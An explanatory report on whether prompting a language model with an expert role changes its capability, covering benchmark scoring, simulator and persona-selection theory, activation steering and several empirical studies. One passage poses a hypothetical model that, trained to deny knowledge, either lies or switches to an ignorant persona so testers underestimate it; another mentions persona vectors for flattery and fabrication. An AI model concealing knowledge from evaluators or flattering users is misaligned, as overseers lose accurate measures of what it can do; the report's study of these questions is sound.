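# Whether prompting a language model into an expert persona changes what it can do

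## What are the model, the role prompt and the character?

A language model is the program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. A role prompt, or persona prompt, is text that tells the model who it is, such as "You are an expert in physics". People give models expert roles in the hope of better answers. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) traces the habit to the months after ChatGPT's release. By June 2023, a popular guide on Reddit included prompts of the form "Act as a [role]". Researchers have since tried many roles on many kinds of question, often with conflicting results.

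Here is a question from a school physics exam. Someone throws a ball straight up. Ignoring air resistance, what is the ball's acceleration at the highest point of its flight? The options are (A) zero, (B) 9.8 metres per second squared upwards, (C) 9.8 metres per second squared downwards and (D) it depends on the ball's mass. The answer is C because gravity keeps pulling on the ball even when it stops for an instant, though A is a tempting mistake.

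Suppose we ask one model this question three times, each time in a fresh conversation. The first prompt contains only the question. The second opens with "You are an expert in physics", and the third with "You are a seven-year-old". If the model picks C, C and A, has its ability changed?

The runs differ in the text the network receives, and so in everything it computes from that text. The weights, the numbers that training fixes and that determine how a network responds to any text, stay the same because prompting does not retrain the model. Chance may also affect the answer, because chatbots usually choose at random among the more likely continuations, so the same prompt can produce C on one occasion and A on the next. Testers can remove this variation by always taking the most probable continuation, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues did, or average it out by asking many times.

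### From predicting text to playing an assistant

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

The network processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The program running the network picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, until the answer is complete.

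Developers first train a network to do one thing, which is to predict what comes next in a huge quantity of books, web pages and computer code. The result is a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out how much prediction demands. To continue a worked solution to "What is 347 × 28?" correctly, a network needs some method of multiplying. To continue a story in which David secretly wants the job that Linda has asked him to recommend her for, it needs some representation of what each of them wants and knows. However, a base model does not reliably answer questions. Given the physics question, it may supply the letter C, or it may add a second exam question, since exam papers often continue that way.

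A chat model is a base model that developers have trained further on dialogues between a user and an assistant. They adjust its weights to make the assistant's replies more helpful and accurate. Prompting the chat model with an expert role leaves its weights unchanged. Much of this report compares these two kinds of change.

The dialogue itself is still one long string of tokens. Special markers show where each speaker's turn begins or ends, and this arrangement is called the chat format. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from a company that hosts openly available models, describes two chat models built from the same base model with quite different markers, and warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Marks and colleagues gave Claude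 Opus 4.6, a chat model from Anthropic, the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat format. Instead of writing a poem, it continued the text as if the request were a line in a programmer's notebook file, adding closing brackets and software version numbers. Because the format affects the output, lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates*, part of the manual for a program that runs tests on models, has testers put their questions into each chat model's own format.

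A system prompt is a message that comes before the user's first message and contains directions on how the model should act. Roles are often put there, but they can also go at the top of the user's message. In Hugging Face's example, the system prompt describes a friendly chatbot that always talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The model answers, in pirate dialect, that a human can't eat any. The role changed the style of the answer, and its content was still correct. An expert role may likewise make an answer sound more expert without improving its content.

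The pirate is a character, meaning the speaker whose words the model produces under a given prompt. A chat model has a character even when nobody names a role. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, observe that models can represent many personas but "typically default to a helpful Assistant identity" that further training has cultivated. The first run of the physics question therefore had a character too, the default assistant. The experiment compares three characters, and none of its runs shows the network without one.

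### How a test turns answers into a score

One question is weak evidence of what a model can do, so researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a fixed scoring rule. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced a widely used one, MMLU, in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. They chose multiple choice partly because free text is hard to grade. Their prompt ended with "Answer:", and they compared the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D as the next token. The most probable letter counted as the model's answer, and accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly.

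Accuracy on a multiple-choice test has to be compared with chance, which is 25% when each question has four options. In 2020 the three smaller versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about what guessing would produce. The largest scored 43.9%. People without special training, recruited online, scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%. Leading models now score over 90%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so an expert role could raise their scores on such a test by less than ten points.

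Where the number of options varies, the chance level is an average:

chance level = (1/*N*) × (1/*k*₁ + 1/*k*₂ + … + 1/*k*ₙ)

Here *N* is the number of questions and each *k* is the number of options for one question. A three-question test with two, four and five options has a chance level of about 32%. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026) includes such a calculation for real exam questions. Two small models, Mathstral and a version of LLaMA, got 21.94% and 31.01% of the multiple-choice questions right. Neither score was significantly above guessing, but a reader who saw only LLaMA's score might have thought it knew nearly a third of the course.

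To find out what a role does, one needs a further number, the no-role baseline: the score of the same model on the same questions with no role prompt. Luz de Araujo and colleagues define the advantage of an expert role as a simple difference:

advantage = accuracy with the expert role − accuracy with no role

Their prompts included "You are an expert in physics" and "You are a person with primary school level education". Suppose a model scores 71% with the first prompt and 60% with the second. The expert role may have raised the score, or the primary-school role may have lowered it. If the model scores 72% with no role, the expert role didn't help, and the primary-school role lowered the score by 12 points. Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed 21 earlier papers and found that some had no such baseline, so their results can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

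Many of the things people ask a model for, such as an essay, a diagnosis with reasons or a piece of legal advice, have no multiple-choice answer to check. Researchers often use another model to grade these replies. The grader receives the question, the answer and usually a marking scheme or a reference answer, and it returns a mark. In another version, it picks the better of two answers. This is cheap and works on free text, but graders can reward length or a confident tone. That is a problem when testing role prompts, because tone is what a role is most certain to change. Luz de Araujo and colleagues avoided the problem by using only questions with a checkable answer and extracting that answer from the reply with a fixed text pattern.

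A score also depends on whether the model may write out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps are called written working, or chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A system that answered at once said "sugar cube" and defended this at some length. A system that wrote out its working considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, then chose a coffee bean as the better fit, especially given the mention of morning light.

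The gain comes from extra computation. A network can do only a limited amount of calculation to produce one token, and Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, cite theoretical work showing that many problems with several dependent steps need more than that. Each token of working adds another round of calculation, which can use the results already written. The same model can therefore fail a task when it can write only a little working and pass when it can write more. The original MMLU procedure allows no working, because it takes the letter straight after "Answer:".

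### Performance and capability

A performance is not always good evidence of the performer's skill. A concert pianist in a room without a piano can't perform a Chopin nocturne, but still knows how to play one. If someone who has never had a lesson sits at a player piano, which works its own keys from a paper roll, the nocturne will be flawless even though the person has no skill.

Performance is the score a model gets under a particular prompt and test procedure. Capability is what the model can do under suitable conditions, which one score may understate. Millière and Rathkopf use the psychologists' word "competence" for much the same thing as capability. They complain that researchers readily suspect that a model with a good score lacks the ability being tested, but rarely that a model with a bad score has it.

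A test score can overstate or understate what a model knows. If the test questions were in its training text, a problem called contamination, the model may be repeating answers it has seen before. A score can also be too low. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) reports that the 7-billion-weight version of DeepMind's Chinchilla beat chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, only when it was scored on the text of the answers. When it was scored on the letters A to D, it seemed to be guessing. The model evidently knew some of the material but could not connect an answer with its letter.

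Instead of asking a model which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" is better English, a tester can check which one the network gives the higher probability. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes looking for a model's competence in these probabilities and treating its prompted answers as its performance. A textbook treatment, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), makes a similar point about false-belief tests, which ask what someone who missed a change in the situation will do. A base model may give the right completion the higher probability even if it can't reply in the required format.

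Elicitation is the search for prompts, settings or training that bring out a capability a model already has, and assigning an expert role is an easy way to attempt it. It is harder to decide which conditions count as "suitable". They can include a piano for the pianist but not ten years of lessons for a beginner, because the lessons create the skill. A prompt that contained a worked solution to the ball problem would be closer to a lesson. "You are an expert in physics" contains no physics, so if it raises a score, the physics must have come from somewhere else.

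That still leaves open whether the capability belongs to the model or the character. Marks and colleagues insist that the assistant, as a character, is very different from the network that produces its words. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, used "model" and "assistant" as near synonyms because its models are designed to play only that one participant. The October 2026 revision calls the model GPT instead, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Treating the two words as synonyms is harmless in everyday use, but it becomes a problem when the same weights answer a multiple-choice question with C when playing a physicist and A when playing a child.

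The capability could belong to any of three things. It may belong to the network, in which case the model can solve the ball problem and the child role only hides the solution. It may belong to the character, in which case the physicist can solve the problem and the seven-year-old cannot, regardless of what the weights would produce under another prompt. This way of talking comes easily to simulator theorists, who regard the trained network as something that can produce the words of many characters. Or it may belong to the network under a given prompt, in which case "this model can solve the problem" is incomplete unless it specifies the prompt.

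## Why might a role change what a model can do?

Simulator theory tries to explain how a role could bring out physics that the prompt doesn't contain. Base models learn to predict text written by many people, who know different things and make different mistakes. A model can predict the next word better if it can infer what sort of person is writing. Correct physics is more likely to follow if the writer seems to be a physicist than if the writer seems to be a young child.

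### Learning from many authors

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives an example. A model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family continued a story in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. In one version, Pat is a physicist and predicts that they will fall at the same rate. In the other, Pat has never seen the demonstration and predicts that the bowling ball will land first. The second continuation went on to explain that Pat was wrong because a vacuum chamber has no air resistance. A test that scored only Pat's prediction would have marked the model wrong, even though its output also contained the correct explanation.

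Andreas also built an example simple enough to check in full. In it, a committee with equal numbers of three types of author writes an encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article has a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 of these articles, each ten statements long, and trained a small network on them without labels showing who wrote each one.

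The network's own articles resembled the committee's, with 31% consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and 36% only with an O-type author. Andreas then examined its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a text. By the fifth token of an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from them with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time. The network can imitate an author who believes A, even though it makes little sense to ask what the network as a whole believes.

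Andreas concludes from this and from studies of larger models that models predicting text sometimes form partial representations of what its author believes, wants and intends, and that these representations affect what the model writes next. Andreas adds that the evidence covers only narrow aspects of belief and intention, and that real models often fail to track them.

The evidence closest to an expert role comes from a test by Lin and colleagues, which Andreas recounts. The test uses questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard prompt, about 38% of the answers were truthful. A prompt that attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had thought about them carefully, raised this to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Neither prompt contained anything about the test questions, but the professor prompt also included truthful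 answers to other questions and described a wish to be truthful, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the professor role.

### Simulators and characters

The theory's name comes from a September 2022 essay by the writer Janus, which the blog Astral Codex Ten retells in plain terms. Janus compared a language model to the laws of physics, because the model determines how texts unfold much as physical law determines how events unfold. The model is distinct from the characters in its texts, so a character's failure to answer a question doesn't show that the model can't produce the answer. Similarly, when one person fails an exam, we don't conclude that physics rules out passing it. Janus told of a user who got a poor answer from a model, then got a good one by asking how a super-smart AI would answer the same question. On this view, the model was continuing a text both times rather than trying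 to answer the question, and the second text had a cleverer speaker. This is one anecdote about an early model, but the second prompt is a simple form of expert prompt.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, add that the model need not settle on one character. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers your questions about it. If you give up and ask what the object was, then have the chatbot generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because it had never chosen one. Similarly, each new line of a conversation rules out some of the characters the model could be playing, and a role prompt rules out many at once.

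Shanahan and colleagues offer a way of talking about the network's behaviour, and take no position on whether the network contains anything that corresponds to a character. Andreas's claim is about the activations, so an experiment could refute it. Shanahan and colleagues also write mainly about base models, which hardly anyone uses directly.

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues extends the theory to chat models. Training on text gives the network a range of possible characters, with a probability for each. Chat training then provides evidence about which character the assistant is, because each approved reply makes the characters who would have given it more probable and the others less so. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began answering other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, even claiming that the United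 States had 38 states. The persona selection model would explain odd results like this one, since most people who used those bird names lived in that century.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that a chat model only ever simulates one character. Marks and colleagues think instead that chat training leaves a range of possible assistant characters, which the conversation can narrow further, and that a model sometimes drops out of character. They also accept that chat training can teach new skills. For example, no character in the text the model first learned from could use Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the network has to learn that the assistant can.

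They leave open how the network comes to play one character rather than another, but they use an imaginary case to show why this matters for testing. A network can play Alice, whose knowledge runs up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob honestly doesn't know what happened, so a tester who saw only Bob's answers would conclude that the model didn't know either.

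A network can predict what a person would write without running a small working copy of that person. For example, it can continue a printed multiplication table by multiplying, without representing whoever typed it. School physics may be similar, with the network finding the ball's acceleration in the same way whoever is supposed to be speaking. *Fictionalism about Personas* objects that taking simulation literally raises a series of difficult conceptual questions, and proposes that personas are just fictional characters the model generates. On this view, there may be a physicist in the text without a simulated physicist in the network. A role could still affect the score, but only by changing which of the network's results appear in the text.

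### The theory as a formula

Andreas's encyclopedia is a mixture of authors, and we can treat a model's answers as a mixture of characters in the same way:

P(answer | question, prompt) = Σ P(*c* | question, prompt) × P(answer | question, *c*)

The left side is the probability of an answer, given the question and the prompt. For every character *c*, the probability that *c* is speaking is multiplied by the probability that *c* would give this answer, and the left side is the sum (Σ) of the results.

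Probability theory guarantees a formula very close to this one for any model, but its last term is P(answer | question, prompt, *c*), so the prompt can still affect the answer even when we know who is speaking. Simulator theory, in this simple form, drops the prompt from that term, so a role can matter only by changing the speaker.

Any effect of an expert role may well come from something other than the persona. "You are an expert in physics" also puts the word "physics" in front of the question, and it may lead the model to write a longer answer or show more working. If the role is only extra context, "The next question is about physics" should help just as much, though it assigns no role. A study can separate the two explanations by including a prompt of this kind, rather than comparing an expert role only with no role.

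As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are only two kinds of character, experts, who are right 90% of the time, and laypeople, who are right 50% of the time. With no role prompt, a base model puts 30% of the probability on experts and 70% on laypeople, so it scores 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50 = 62%. Chat training raises the probability of experts to 95%, so the chat model scores 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 50 = 88%. Suppose also that naming either kind of character in the prompt raises its probability to 100%.

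| Prompt | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| No role | 62% | 88% |
| Expert | 90% (+28 points) | 90% (+2 points) |
| Layperson | 50% (−12 points) | 50% (−38 points) |

Three predictions follow.

The network produces every character's answers, so no character can do what the network can't compute, and a prompt that names Einstein adds no physics. Shanahan and colleagues describe a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. However well it plays a knowledgeable assistant, it will still name France, the 2018 winners, as champions. Marks and colleagues explain some strange mistakes in the same way, such as a model's statement that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The assistant character is meant to be good at arithmetic, but the network fails to produce the answer that character would give. Because the network sets the limit, rather than the people who wrote its training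 text, a character could in principle know more than any one of them. Comparisons also have to hold the amount of written working fixed, since more working can raise a score by itself.

A role can lower a score by more than it can raise it only when experts already have a share *s* of more than one half. In the example, experts and laypeople are 40 points apart, so naming an expert adds 40 × (1 − *s*) points and naming a layperson subtracts 40 × *s*. The chat model meets the condition. The base model does not, and in the example it has 28 points to gain and 12 to lose. The test with Professor Smith falls in between, with a gain of 20 points and a loss of at least 18.

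Expert roles help base models more than chat models. A chat model already answers mostly as a competent character would, so naming an expert changes little. The example assumes that chat training changes only how often the model answers as each character and leaves each character's accuracy unchanged. If so, a base model with an expert prompt should do about as well as the chat model. Researchers disagree about whether chat training also adds abilities. If it does, a role alone may not bring a base model up to the chat model's level.

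Real prompts will rarely move the whole share. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, an online essay, points out that praising a character helps only if characters praised that way on the internet answer correctly more often. Its example of praise that backfires is Jane, who has an IQ of 9,000, an unlimited computer and perfect honesty. Nobody introduces a real expert like that. Real physicists don't often open with "I am an expert in physics" either, so even the ordinary role prompt may be fairly weak evidence about who is speaking. The role also adds less when the question itself, such as a neatly laid out postgraduate problem, already suggests a competent author.

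A role's effect on the score also depends on how testers pick the model's answer. The formula gives the expected score when the answer is drawn at random according to the model's probabilities, but many testers take the most probable answer instead. Suppose the mixture gives C a probability of 62% on the ball question. C is then always chosen, so an expert role that raises its probability to 90% adds nothing to the score. Under this procedure, a role can change the score only on questions where it changes which answer is most probable.

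### What researchers have found inside networks

The formula holds as arithmetic whether or not networks contain anything like a character. Researchers check for one by looking for directions in the activations, which are patterns of numbers that grow stronger when a model shows some trait. They can then steer the model by adding such a pattern to the activations while it writes. Steering changes neither the prompt nor the weights, so its effects can't come from extra words in the prompt.

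Marks and colleagues describe 2025 work in which Chen and others found "persona vectors", which are directions in a model's activations for traits such as evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. Adding a vector brought out its trait. System prompts, worked examples and further training moved the activations along the same directions, which suggests that for these traits a prompt does something more specific than add context. However, the effects that Marks and colleagues report are on how the model behaves, and making more things up doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost knowledge.

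Lu and colleagues studied a much larger set of 275 roles. They had three chat models, with between 27 and 70 billion weights, answer 240 questions in each role under five different system prompts. They averaged each role's activations over its answers, then looked for the main direction along which these averages varied. In all three models, roles such as consultant, reviewer and evaluator were towards one end, and roles such as ghost and bard were towards the other. The default assistant was almost at the consultant end. The paper defines the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average role to the default assistant.

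Steering along this axis changed which character the model played. When Lu and colleagues gave a Qwen model the role of an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that a team at Alibaba had developed it. When they steered it away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. They had picked 50 roles for this experiment, including researcher, lawyer and debugger, because these lie close to the assistant and the models usually play them while still calling themselves AI. Telling a chat model that it is a lawyer therefore doesn't move it very far from where it started, which is roughly what the third prediction requires. But two characters with similar activations can still have different scores, and the experiment only recorded who the model claimed to be and didn't measure whether its answers were correct.

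The axis seems to exist before chat training. Lu and colleagues took it from the chat versions of two models and used it to steer the base versions as they continued openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the assistant, the base models more often wrote as a therapist or a consultant and less often as someone with a religious purpose. Chat training apparently built the assistant out of helpful human characters that the base models could already produce.

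Studies of features support the same conclusion. A feature is a pattern in the activations that responds to one recognisable thing, and researchers extract thousands of them with a second, smaller network. According to Marks and colleagues, a network that extracts features from a base model's activations typically works well on the chat version too. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active both when the assistant faces an ethical dilemma and when a character in a story does. Chat training does add new features, but they made up less than 1% of the total in a study by Minder and colleagues. Many of them relate to refusals, false information or the markers of the chat format. Marks and colleagues warn that the tools may be better at finding old features than new ones. A small number of new features could also still matter a good deal, so the percentage doesn't measure how much ability chat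 training adds.

The findings above do not measure ability, but Lu and colleagues did measure it in an experiment meant to make models safer. They used "activation capping", which stops the activations from drifting too far from the assistant's end of the axis. Harmful replies to prompts that gave the model a harmful role fell by nearly 60%. Scores on general knowledge, school mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence did not fall, and some rose slightly. This suggests that capping does not reduce ability, but it is little evidence about expert roles. The same paper found that practical and technical questions already keep a model close to the assistant's end, so the cap may have barely changed the activations on most of these tests.

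Chen, Wang and colleagues (a separate team from the one behind persona vectors) tested the effect of personality on ability in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026). They steered four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights towards the high or low end of five personality traits, such as extraversion and openness, and tested them on six benchmarks. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, all ten personalities lowered the average score. Low extraversion was the worst, at 39.5 points. On a test of following instructions, all ten raised the average score by 11 to 15 points.

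Introverts and extraverts both did worse at reasoning than a model with no particular personality, so something other than personality must be at work. The cause is probably the steering, which adds numbers that the network would not have computed. Enough of that will disturb any calculation. The difference between the two ends of a trait is better evidence that character affects ability, since steering disturbs the model at both ends. For openness, this difference averaged about 12 points across models and tests, and the direction was the same about nine times in ten. Some of the effect may therefore come from the character.

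Other studies give more reason to suspect the steering method. When *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) steered a small Llama model towards an educational manner, its text became less coherent and its accuracy on MMLU fell from 66.1% to 24.7%, about what guessing would produce. A plain instruction in the prompt kept accuracy far higher, so the manner itself is unlikely to explain the drop. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered a 70-billion-parameter model towards honesty by two methods. One lowered its MMLU score by 16 points and the other by about 3. The trait was the same, so most of the larger loss must come from how the researchers applied it.

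*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) comes closest to steering a model towards expertise. It steered four models towards personas associated with good reasoning, such as an interpreter, in certain paragraphs of their answers. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, three of them gained between 0.8 and 4.4 points. The fourth, Phi-4-reasoning, fell from 53.0% to 38.5%. Small gains and a large loss fit the second prediction for chat models, but damage from steering would produce much the same results.

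These effects may also shrink as models grow. Chen and colleagues compared Qwen models of five sizes and found that the effect on reasoning peaked at 7 billion weights and had nearly vanished at 14 billion. In *Persona Matters* (2026), steering changed the quality of short written answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.172 in a model with 4 billion weights and 0.021 in one with 32 billion. Perhaps a larger network solves a problem in much the same way whichever persona it has. The same amount of steering may also disturb a larger network less, in which case the trend would be due more to the steering than to the personas.

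## Do expert roles make answers more accurate?

Two studies from 2023 reported that expert roles greatly improve a chat model's answers. In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, write its own role prompts. For each of 52,000 instructions, the model described the ideal person to carry it out, then answered as that person. GPT-4, a stronger model, compared 500 of these answers with answers written without a role. It judged the expert answer better in 48.5% of cases and the ordinary one better in 23%.

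We can't conclude that the expert answers were more accurate, because nobody checked them against correct ones. They were also longer, averaging 138 words against 108, which may have swayed the grader. The role prompts were also unusually informative. For the instruction "Describe the structure of an atom", GPT-3.5 described a physicist who knows that an atom has a central nucleus and that electrons orbit it in shells, which is a good part of the answer. Since the model wrote this description before answering, we might equally say it was working out the answer in writing.

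Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) measured accuracy instead, in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* They hand-picked 750 reasoning questions to avoid the faulty ones common in benchmarks, and gave them to six chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Expert roles raised accuracy by an average of 1%. If roles had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five (p = 0.21). Expert roles may still help slightly, but not nearly as much as Xu and colleagues described.

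### Roles and written working

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did check answers in the other early study, *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*. They tested a version of GPT-3.5 on 12 sets of reasoning questions. Their role prompt was a short conversation. For maths, the user tells the model that it is an excellent maths teacher who always teaches problems correctly, and that the user is one of its students. The prompt then includes an enthusiastic reply that the model had written earlier, accepting the role, followed by the question. The researchers compared this prompt with the question alone, and with the question followed by "Let's think step by step".

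The role beat the no-role baseline on ten of the 12 tests. On the other two, the model already scored over 97% and the role made almost no difference. These are seven of the results:

| Test | Does the model write working unasked? | No role | "Step by step" | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | No | 23.8% | 53.2% | 84.2% |
| Following a coin through flips | No | 55.2% | 98.8% | 89.4% |
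| Following objects that people swap | No | 38.7% | 73.5% | 67.7% |
| AQuA (mathematics) | Yes | 53.5% | 53.9% | 63.8% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | Yes | 75.3% | 76.3% | 83.8% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | Yes | 76.0% | 79.6% | 78.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | Yes | 74.5% | 68.8% | 77.2% |

On the three tests where the model did not write out any working unless told to, the role added an average of 41 points. On the other nine, it added about three. When asked to join the last letters of "Williams Reza Ashton Lillian", the model with no role immediately wrote "saznln". When told to act as a teacher, it went through the names one at a time and got the right answer, "sann". Kong and colleagues suggest that the role helps by prompting the model to write out its working.

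If so, the three largest gains have little to do with expertise. The instruction to think step by step beat the role on two of the three tests. The roles on those two tests also weren't experts in the ordinary sense. One was a coin that always knows which side is up, and the other was a recorder who "will fully record the whole process", which is close to an instruction to write down the steps.

The gains on AQuA and SVAMP need another explanation, since the model was already writing out its working and the step-by-step instruction added a point at most. Kong and colleagues think the role led to better working. In one of their examples, the model with no role adds 4 feet to 3 inches and gets 7 inches, but in the teacher role it converts the feet to inches first. Roles unrelated to maths helped nearly as much as the mathematician role on AQuA, where the model scored 60.2% as a mathematician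 and 59.8% as either a police officer or a farmer. The model did worse than with no role only as a careless student or a maths beginner.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. A prompt that said "From now on, you are a math teacher" and asked for an answer to the question scored 57.1% on AQuA. Adding praise for the teacher and the enthusiastic reply raised the score to 63.8%. Kong and colleagues compared these wordings on AQuA itself, so part of the increase may come from choosing the wording that happened to score best there. The largest gain, 60 points for GPT-3.5 on the last-letters test, was only seven points for Llama 2 and three for Vicuna, another open model.

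The results of Kong and colleagues are also closer to those of Vaugrante and colleagues than they first appear. On the two benchmarks that both studies used, Kong and colleagues found gains of 2.7 points (CommonsenseQA) and 1 point (StrategyQA).

### 162 roles compared with none

Developers' guides nevertheless recommended roles for hard technical problems. In spring 2024, Anthropic's *Give Claude a role* said that an appropriate role could help Claude with complex logic, mathematics or coding, even where it had struggled without one.

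Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested this kind of advice on a much larger scale. The final version, from 2024, covers 162 roles. Of these, 112 are occupations, such as lawyer and software engineer, and the rest are relationships, such as mother, friend and boss. The 2,410 questions come from MMLU and cover 26 subjects. Each role appears in four prompts: "You are a lawyer", "You are talking to a lawyer", and a version of each that begins with "Imagine". A full run takes over 1.5 million prompts per model, and the study used nine open models trained to follow instructions.

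Zheng and colleagues estimated the effect of each role with a regression that allows for some models being better overall. No role significantly improved on using none. Most made no significant difference, and a few lowered the score, as "ecologist" did for Mistral. None of the 162 roles had a significant effect on two Qwen models, with 7 and 72 billion weights.

A lawyer role might help with legal questions but not with chemistry, so an average over all subjects could hide a benefit. Zheng and colleagues therefore compared roles that matched the field of the question with roles that didn't. The matching roles scored 0.004 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, or about four more correct answers per thousand questions. The difference is statistically significant because there were so many answers, but it is too small for a user to notice.

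They also found that prompts like "You are talking to a lawyer" worked slightly better than prompts like "You are a lawyer". This is weak evidence against the idea that a role helps by making the model an expert, because the comparison covers all 162 roles, and most of them are unrelated to any given question.

Accuracy rose considerably when Zheng and colleagues picked, for each question, whichever role had done best on it. With 162 roles to choose from, accuracy would rise even if each role only changed the answer at random, just as a student who could submit 162 guesses at a four-option question and keep the best one would almost always get it right. The gain therefore doesn't show that every question has an expert role suited to it.

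Zheng and colleagues tried several methods of choosing the best role for each question in advance. Most barely beat picking a role at random, and with Qwen they did worse. In one method, they trained a small network to recognise a question's field, which it did with 78.1% accuracy, and then used the role that had done best on other questions in that field. In another, they trained a network to predict the best roles directly. They also found little that distinguished the more successful roles. How common a role's name is and how closely the prompt resembles the question explained only a little of the variation.

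The first version of the paper, from 2023, tested three older models, FLAN-T5, LLaMA 2 and OPT-IML. DailyAI, a news site, quoted its finding that a role "can effectively improve the performance of LLMs by at least 20%" compared with a prompt without one. The final version tested mostly newer models and found no such improvement.

The two versions hardly disagree about expert roles. The Markup (2024) interviewed three of the researchers about the first version, and one of them, David Jurgens, said even then that matching the role to the topic of the question brought no benefit. Another, Jiaxin Pei, had expected engineer roles to do better on engineering questions and was surprised that they didn't. Having a role seemed to help the older models, whether or not the role was related to the question.

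### Experts, names and favourite colours

Luz de Araujo and colleagues looked beyond MMLU, testing nine chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 27 tasks with 21,575 questions. The tasks included logic puzzles, mathematics that requires a written answer, and a harder version of MMLU. They also proposed three measures of whether a role affects scores as it should.

An expert role should at least not make a model's answers less accurate, so the expertise advantage, which is the model's accuracy with the role minus its accuracy without one, should be zero or more.

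Details that have nothing to do with the task, such as a name or a favourite colour, should make no difference. The measure of robustness is the advantage of whichever irrelevant role does worst:

robustness = min(advantage of role 1, advantage of role 2, …, advantage of role *n*)

Ideally this is zero. If the worst of twelve names costs a model six points, its robustness is −6.

Details that are relevant should change the score in the expected direction. A person with a graduate education should do better than one with a primary-school education, for example. Fidelity compares the expected ranking of such roles with the ranking of their actual scores, using a standard measure called Kendall's rank correlation. When there are no ties, this is:

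fidelity = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Six levels of education make 15 pairs. If a model's scores put 14 pairs in the expected order and reverse one, its fidelity is (14 − 1)/15, or about 0.87. A fidelity of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

Expert roles helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. These figures overstate the benefit because they include tasks with no significant change. With roles tailored to each question, the largest Llama model didn't get significantly worse on any task, but with one kind of tailored role it improved on only 37% of tasks and showed no significant change on the other 63%. The largest Gemma model got worse on 22% of tasks when it played narrow specialists, and improved on only half as many.

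The simplest expert prompts, such as "You are an expert in biology", raised scores slightly on average, but the gain was not statistically significant. The effect varied by subject, and the pattern was similar across models. Expert roles improved history scores or left them unchanged, but in physics and engineering they lowered scores or made no difference. "You are an expert in physics" would probably not have helped much with the ball problem.

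More specialised roles did better. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had a Gemma model read each question and name a suitable expert at three levels of specialisation, such as history, ancient history and Minoan civilisation. The two narrower levels produced significant gains in accuracy over no role, and each step in specialisation added 0.8 percentage points.

However, a narrow role also contains a hint about the question. A prompt that mentions an expert in the properties of the ceiling function, which rounds numbers up, indicates which piece of mathematics to use. Smaller models got this hint from a larger one. The study had no prompt that named the topic without assigning a role, so we can't tell how much of the 0.8 points came from the role and how much from the hint.

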